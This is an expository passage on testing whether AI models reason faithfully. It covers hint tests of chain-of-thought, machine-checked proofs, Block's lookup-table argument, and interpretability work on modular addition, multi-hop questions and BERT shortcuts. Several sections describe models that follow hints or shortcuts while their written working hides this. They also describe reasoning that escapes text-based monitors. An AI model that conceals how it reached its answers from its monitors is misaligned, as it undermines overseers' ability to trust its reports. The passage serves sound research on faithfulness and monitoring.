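Another kind of test adds a hint to the question and checks whether the trace mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version, which takes open-ended questions that the model answers correctly and adds a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the switch, because the model is unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance. The score is the share of switched answers whose trace mentions the hint's influence. If a model switches on 50 questions and its trace mentions that influence on 20 of them, it scores 40%.

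A model's written working often doesn't show how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure in which the answer changes to match the hint while the written working stays almost the same.

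In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models hints containing the right answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by the solution. If a model was right with the hint and wrong without it, they counted its trace as shortcut reasoning. Chance may explain some of these cases, because the problems were hard enough that a model might solve them on one attempt and fail on the next.

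They also trained small models on problems where the question's number was the answer. These models learned to use the number while still writing plausible working. GPT-4o read one such model's working on mathematics problems and detected the shortcut with an F1 score of only 0.62. A method that measured how early the model became confident in its answer scored 0.90. The model's confidence was usually high from the start when it used the shortcut, and rose gradually when it did not.

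Traces are more informative when the model has to do a calculation to use the hint. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models given such hints tend to write the calculation in the trace. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated the result across eleven models.

As Nwadike and colleagues explain, a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, so it may be unable to solve a problem that needs many dependent steps unless it writes down intermediate results. Written working is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer on a problem it couldn't solve without that working than on one it could answer immediately.

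A model's written steps may affect its answer even when they leave out something important, such as a hint it was given. The hint may influence which steps the model writes, and those steps may then produce the answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava, who argued in 2025 that many tests confuse whether the steps are a complete account with whether they caused the answer.

According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier work shows that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the trace. A good result on school mathematics therefore doesn't show that the same model's traces are faithful in medicine.

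### Proofs that a computer can check

When the task is to prove a theorem, the written steps are the answer. If they are valid, the theorem is true, whether or not they reflect how the model found them. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules, so there is no need for a judge who might miss an unsupported step.

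In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded linear operator is a type of rule for moving the points of such a space. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is five pages long and that the proof passed a computer check.

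A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that it is the statement they care about. Of 290 computer-checked files OpenAI released with its mathematics papers in October, about 38 did not state the theorem claimed in the corresponding paper, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

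*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) checked both Claude's proof and its formal statement. The auditors rebuilt the proof on their own computer, and three separate checking programs accepted it. They also confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces, which mattered because mathematicians had already found counterexamples in a broader class of spaces in the 1980s. When they removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, the proof no longer passed.

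Claude can't have copied this proof from its training data, because nobody had solved the problem before. Two papers from 2023 had claimed the opposite result. Contamination is therefore less of a concern for a famous open problem than for school mathematics. Success on an obscure problem is less reassuring, because a solution may already be in print. Novaknown reports that 14 of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős turned out to be in earlier papers. A model can also combine known ideas, as mathematicians do, but it still has to fit them together into a valid argument.

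The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November shows that a proof can be valid without being understood. The hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Lean's shared library already contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis, so there was little risk of proving the wrong statement.

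Every program that checked the proof has accepted it, but nobody can yet explain why it works. Andrew Sutherland, who ran most of the checks, said he was "more confident that this proof is correct than any proof I have ever encountered".

A successful proof doesn't show how often the model fails. We know about these two proofs because they worked. A model that produced a thousand wrong proofs for each right one could have the same public record if a computer filtered out the wrong ones. OpenAI's October release gives a rare indication of the success rate. The company gave a model about 4,000 problems and published results in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group covers one problem, about 9% led to a published result.

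That is impressive for unsolved problems, but it doesn't show what happened on the other 91%. A model that recognised its failures would be much easier to trust than one that produced convincing false proofs, and we can't tell from the figures which kind this is. Some errors also reached the published papers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 within a day.

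A finished proof also doesn't show how the model found it. The search may have involved false starts, lucky guesses and a lot of trial and error that need not appear in the final version. In the case of the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to "the right situation" and that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. He also tried to summarise Claude's parts of the argument, but warned that his summary "might make zero sense".

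## Can any test of behaviour be enough, or must one look inside?

A checked proof establishes its theorem no matter how the model found the proof. But most answers come without one, and a model's written working may not show how it reached them. That leaves the model's behaviour, meaning which answers it gives to which inputs. Any test samples only some of this behaviour, and philosophers have asked whether even a complete record would be enough to tell if the model reasons correctly.

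### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that passing would not show intelligence, even if we also knew how the machine would have answered every question the judge didn't ask. By intelligence he meant the possession of thought or reason. His argument has five premises:

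1. People can type only so many different strings of sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. With enough time and money, a team could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A very simple machine could use this list. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. When the judge types again, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.
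4. This machine would reply sensibly to anything a judge could type within the hour.
5. The machine is not intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

So a system could reply sensibly to anything and still not be intelligent. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The fifth premise is the easiest to dispute. We normally judge intelligence by what people say and do, so Block may seem to be giving the word a new meaning. He replies with the case of a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we learn the man's method, we stop treating the games as evidence of his skill, so our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that intelligent-looking behaviour can be misleading.

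*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Anyone who argues this has to identify something missing from the behaviour, which is difficult if every answer within the hour is as sensible as a person's.

Block's conclusion allows intelligent systems to work differently from people. He imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds process information very differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His argument rules out only one way of producing behaviour, so a model could still reason validly by a method that no person uses.

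### How large the table would have to be

One objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, assuming 100 sentences per conversation and 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences.

A smaller version of the table stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type, so only the judge's sentences multiply the number of entries. With 10^15 choices each time, the table would still need 10^90 replies by the judge's sixth sentence, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, estimates that less than a minute of conversation would exhaust a memory the size of the universe.

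Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, and an example that nobody could build can still refute a definition. He is right about definitions, but someone testing a real model wants to know how that model works, and can ignore any method that wouldn't fit inside it.

Shieber accepts Block's logic but argues that the test can still provide extremely strong evidence. He adds the condition that a system must reply sensibly without storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, which rules out memorising the replies. No physical machine could hold enough memorised replies to pass a test of reasonable length, so passing shows that the machine produces replies in some other way.

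Shieber also needs to get from a sample of replies to a general ability. Suppose that a system can answer no more than half of all possible questions, and that a tester picks k questions at random. The probability that it gets more than three quarters of them right is less than

e^(−k/16).

The bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it applies only to questions from the source that the tester samples. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails to show that a machine could pass without being intelligent. He doesn't claim to have proved that a machine that passes is intelligent.

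Block objects that a limit on storage is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds one to a test of behaviour has conceded his main point. He is right, but the concession is small, because a developer can know how large a model is without understanding how it works.

### Short rules that are wrong

A limit on a model's size rules out large lookup tables much better than it rules out shortcuts in general. For example, there are about 10^40 pairs of 20-digit numbers, far too many to store, so a model that correctly adds random pairs can't be looking up the sums. But it could still be carrying digits correctly except when a carry has to pass through eight columns in a row. That faulty rule would fit in a few lines of code and would fail on fewer than one random pair in ten million.

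Short rules can also work surprisingly well in conversation. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code, mainly by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a machine with a fairly small table and a set of such tricks might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation.

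A varied test makes this kind of mixture less credible, because each new kind of question needs another trick or more stored replies. A model that does well on thousands of different kinds of problem probably has some fairly general methods, but those methods may still fail in rare cases, as in the long-carry example.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Some tasks are so small that a complete table of answers would easily fit inside a network, so we can't tell from the network's size whether it uses one. One such task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. If the clock has 113 hours instead of 12, there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers to add.

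In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of these pairs. At first it memorised them and did badly on the rest. Much later in training, it got nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. A table of the training pairs could not have produced this result, but the score didn't show what the network was doing. The researchers worked that out from its parameters and internal activity.

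The network places the numbers around a circle. The number a gets the angle θ_a = 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the sequence of numbers goes around the circle. The network then adds in three steps:

1. It represents a by cos θ_a and sin θ_a, and b by cos θ_b and sin θ_b.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using identities such as cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b.
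3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

The network does this for five values of k and adds up the scores, which makes the right answer stand out more from the others. When Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the network's output that came from these five values, its performance collapsed, but it improved slightly when they removed everything else.

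Zhong, Liu and colleagues then found a second method, which they describe in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). Some networks also place the numbers on a circle, but take the midpoint between the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint has the coordinates

cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) × [ cos((θ_a + θ_b)/2), sin((θ_a + θ_b)/2) ].

The part in square brackets depends only on the sum, so the network can work out the answer from the line through the centre and the midpoint. The factor in front depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are nearly opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and gives a weak signal. The network can handle such pairs with other values of k, for which the two numbers are not opposite.

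Zhong and colleagues call the two methods "clock", which adds the angles, and "pizza", which uses the midpoint. Changing how the network's attention combines information from the two inputs was enough to switch the network from one method to the other.

The two methods give the same answer to every valid input, so ε is zero over the whole task. Counting right answers could not tell them apart even if every pair were tested. The size of the right answer's lead over the other answers in the network's output does provide a clue, because a pizza network gives it a smaller lead when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

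If the training set had included all 12,769 pairs, a lookup table would also have scored 100%, so the score could not have shown whether the network was adding.

### Changing a quantity inside the network

Researchers often study a network with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from the network's internal activity. If a probe can predict whether the first number in a sum is even, the activity contains that information, but the network may not be using it. Neither the clock method nor the pizza method has a step that depends on whether a number is even.

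To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers can change it and see what happens to the answer. For the clock method, such an intervention could work as follows:

1. Give the network 20 + 30, which it correctly answers with 50.
2. Give it 20 + 40, and record the part of its activity that is supposed to represent the angle of the second number.
3. Run 20 + 30 again, but replace that part of the activity with the recorded values.
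4. Compare the new answer with the prediction. If this part really represents the second number, the network should now answer 60.

If the network answered 60, and the same held for many other pairs of numbers, that would be strong evidence that it uses this part of its activity as proposed. If it still answered 50, the proposal would be wrong or incomplete. For example, the network might keep another copy of the number elsewhere.

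This kind of intervention is more specific than deleting part of the activity, because deletion can ruin the answer for many reasons. But both the clock method and the pizza method predict 60, so the experiment would not distinguish them. Finding numbers arranged in a circle would not distinguish them either, because both methods use that arrangement. Internal evidence, like a test item, helps only where the hypotheses predict different results.

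### Questions with a hidden middle step

Large language models are much harder to analyse than networks that only add, but researchers have used similar methods to study how they answer simple two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" A model could reach the right answer by first identifying France and then recalling its capital, or by going straight from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" because the two so often appear together in text.

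*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how language models answer such questions without writing out the steps. In experiments by Biran and colleagues, early layers identified the middle step, which would be France in this example, and later layers used it to find the answer.

Biran and colleagues also found that many wrong answers came from the model identifying the middle step too late, when few layers were left to use it. They tested this with back-patching, which copies activity from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the following layers again. This corrected some of the mistakes, which is good evidence that the timing contributed to them. A probe could have found the middle step in the later layer, but it couldn't have shown that moving it would change the answer.

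A model can contain information about the middle step without using it. Pan and colleagues cite research in which LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the middle step but often failed to apply it to the second part of the question.

Other experiments looked for questions that models answered without the middle step. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that models formed an internal representation of the middle step when they reasoned in two steps, but not when they could answer by direct association. When the researchers removed the questions that allowed this shortcut, performance fell by almost a factor of three.

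Pan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent reasoning ability is illusory. That is reasonable for these questions, but the remaining performance shows that the models could sometimes do both steps. These results don't measure how well a model does when it can write down the middle step before answering.

In a similar example from arithmetic, Lin and colleagues found that models often treated operations as if their order didn't matter, which is true of addition but not of subtraction. This shortcut worked on problems with a fixed template, but performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

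The same survey describes how small transformers learn two-step questions from scratch. They first memorise the training examples, then succeed on new questions from the same distribution, and only then begin to succeed on those from a different distribution, though they often still struggle with the second step. As they improve, the representations of the same middle step become more alike in the middle layers. A model can therefore have high in-distribution accuracy before it has learned to combine facts more generally.

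### Comparing the good and bad copies of BERT

Internal evidence can also come from ordinary held-out examples. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared the ten of the 100 BERT copies that scored best on the HANS sentences that rearrange words with the ten that scored worst. All twenty scored nearly the same on MultiNLI, the dataset they were trained on.

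The researchers combined pairs of copies by running the first few layers of one and passing the result to the remaining layers of the other. If the two copies represent sentences similarly at that point, the combination should still work. They measured its accuracy on MultiNLI for all 190 pairs.

Combining two good copies, or two bad ones, reduced accuracy by almost nothing at any layer. Combining a good copy with a bad one also reduced it very little if the switch came early, but accuracy dropped significantly when the first copy supplied more than three quarters of the layers. A second method, which compares patterns of internal activity directly, showed the difference in the same late layers. The copies therefore seem to build similar information about the sentences and differ mainly in how they use it near the end.

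MultiNLI scores could not separate the two groups, but internal activity on the same examples could. An in-distribution test is therefore limited by scoring only whether answers are right or wrong, and looking inside the model can provide more evidence from the same inputs.

However, Brown and colleagues had used HANS to choose the groups. They didn't test whether their methods could find the groups without it, and a difference between two groups doesn't by itself show which one uses the shortcut.

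### How much of a model can researchers explain?

Nanda and colleagues could explain nearly everything their small network did because it had only one task. No one has done this for a large language model. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how those parts interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). In December 2026 the team wrote that a complete account had proved difficult. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

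The team has had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey says Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks towards problems with more direct practical value.

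Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that we can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Many researchers had thought that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron, partly because a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this mixing to ordinary design problems. After changes to that model's design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret.

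He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, networks should be much easier to study, but knowing what each neuron responds to is not the same as knowing how billions of them together produce an answer.

Better tools may help with that. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. In results they describe as preliminary, it was more reliable than earlier versions at finding the intermediate quantities a model used in its reasoning.

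An explanation may also hold only for the inputs that researchers studied. The same language model can work through the middle step on one question and use a direct association on another, so evidence from a hundred questions doesn't settle how it will answer the next one. Researchers can't check a language model on every question, as they can check a modular addition network on every pair of numbers. Internal evidence therefore also depends on a sample of inputs, but a well-supported mechanism gives us more reason to expect the same behaviour on new inputs than a list of right answers does.

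*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition of the same name to test whether evidence from inside a model can predict if it will still solve difficult mathematics problems after they are altered. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of alteration, and must predict whether the model will answer most of the altered versions correctly. Half of the problems are new, and the final test uses 30 problems that the organisers keep private.

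Štefánik and colleagues tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe of the model's internal activity predicted the result correctly 58% of the time (with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points), and a method based on the model's confidence while it wrote its working did so 69% of the time (about 10 points). Guessing would give 50%, so the probe was barely better than chance. These methods are only starting points for the entrants, and better ones may do much more.

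This competition scores internal methods against the results of running the models on altered problems. A method that scores well therefore predicts failures on those kinds of alteration, but it could still miss a shortcut that none of them exposes.
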